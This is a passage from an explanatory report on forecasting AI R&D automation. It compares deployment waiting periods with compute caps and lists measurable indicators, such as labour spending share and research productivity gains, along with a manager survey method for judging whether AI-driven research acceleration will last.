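| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months (for 60–90 days) | 3.5–5 months (for 60–90 days) | 126 days |

The total delay is longer than a single wait because the rule applies to each new generation of models. It is still modest because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The two sets of figures agree, but this is weak confirmation because both come from models by the AI Futures Project.

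elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, judge compute caps to be about as good as waiting periods, or slightly better. A cap slows research at once, while a waiting period has more of its effect later, so they would ideally combine them. Tadepalli's analysis of Anthropic also favours limits on R&D compute. If ρ is well below zero, a cap should be especially effective, because extra AI labour could not make up for the missing processors.

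### What a forecaster should track

Most of the disagreement is about a few quantities that AI companies could measure. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) suggest that companies record how they divide their compute, how they split their research budget between capital and staff, how many researchers they employ and how those people spend their time. Governments could collect the sensitive figures confidentially and publish only industry totals.

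| Quantity | Reading that favours a lasting acceleration | Reading that favours a compute limit or a short spurt |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in research productivity per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | Above about 15% and rising | Stuck near 9%, or falling |
| Staff and agents as a share of research spending | Stays above about 42% as agents become cheaper | Falls steadily while spending on experiments rises |
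| Software progress when R&D compute grows more slowly | Stays fast | Slows within a year or so |
| Methods found in small experiments | Work equally well in the largest models | Often fail or need retesting near full scale |
| Progress in pretraining compared with easily tested work | Both speed up | Only prompting, tools and chip code speed up |
| Confirmed discoveries in other sciences | Rise along with the number of hypotheses | Stay level while untested hypotheses pile up |

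The 42% in the second row is the minimum labour exponent from Davidson and Houlden's median values. In a well-divided budget, each input's share of spending should match its exponent, so a company's accounts would show directly whether labour was losing its effect if they listed spending on agents separately from spending on experiments. The accounts would be less informative if the company had not yet adjusted its spending to new models.

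A survey could give an answer sooner. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If F is balanced and duplication is ignored, doubling just one input should give about 1.4 times the progress. If managers expected almost no gain from doubling researchers but nearly twice the progress from doubling compute, their answers would suggest that the company was already close to its ceiling. Repeating the survey with each new generation of models would show whether answers were shifting toward this pattern.
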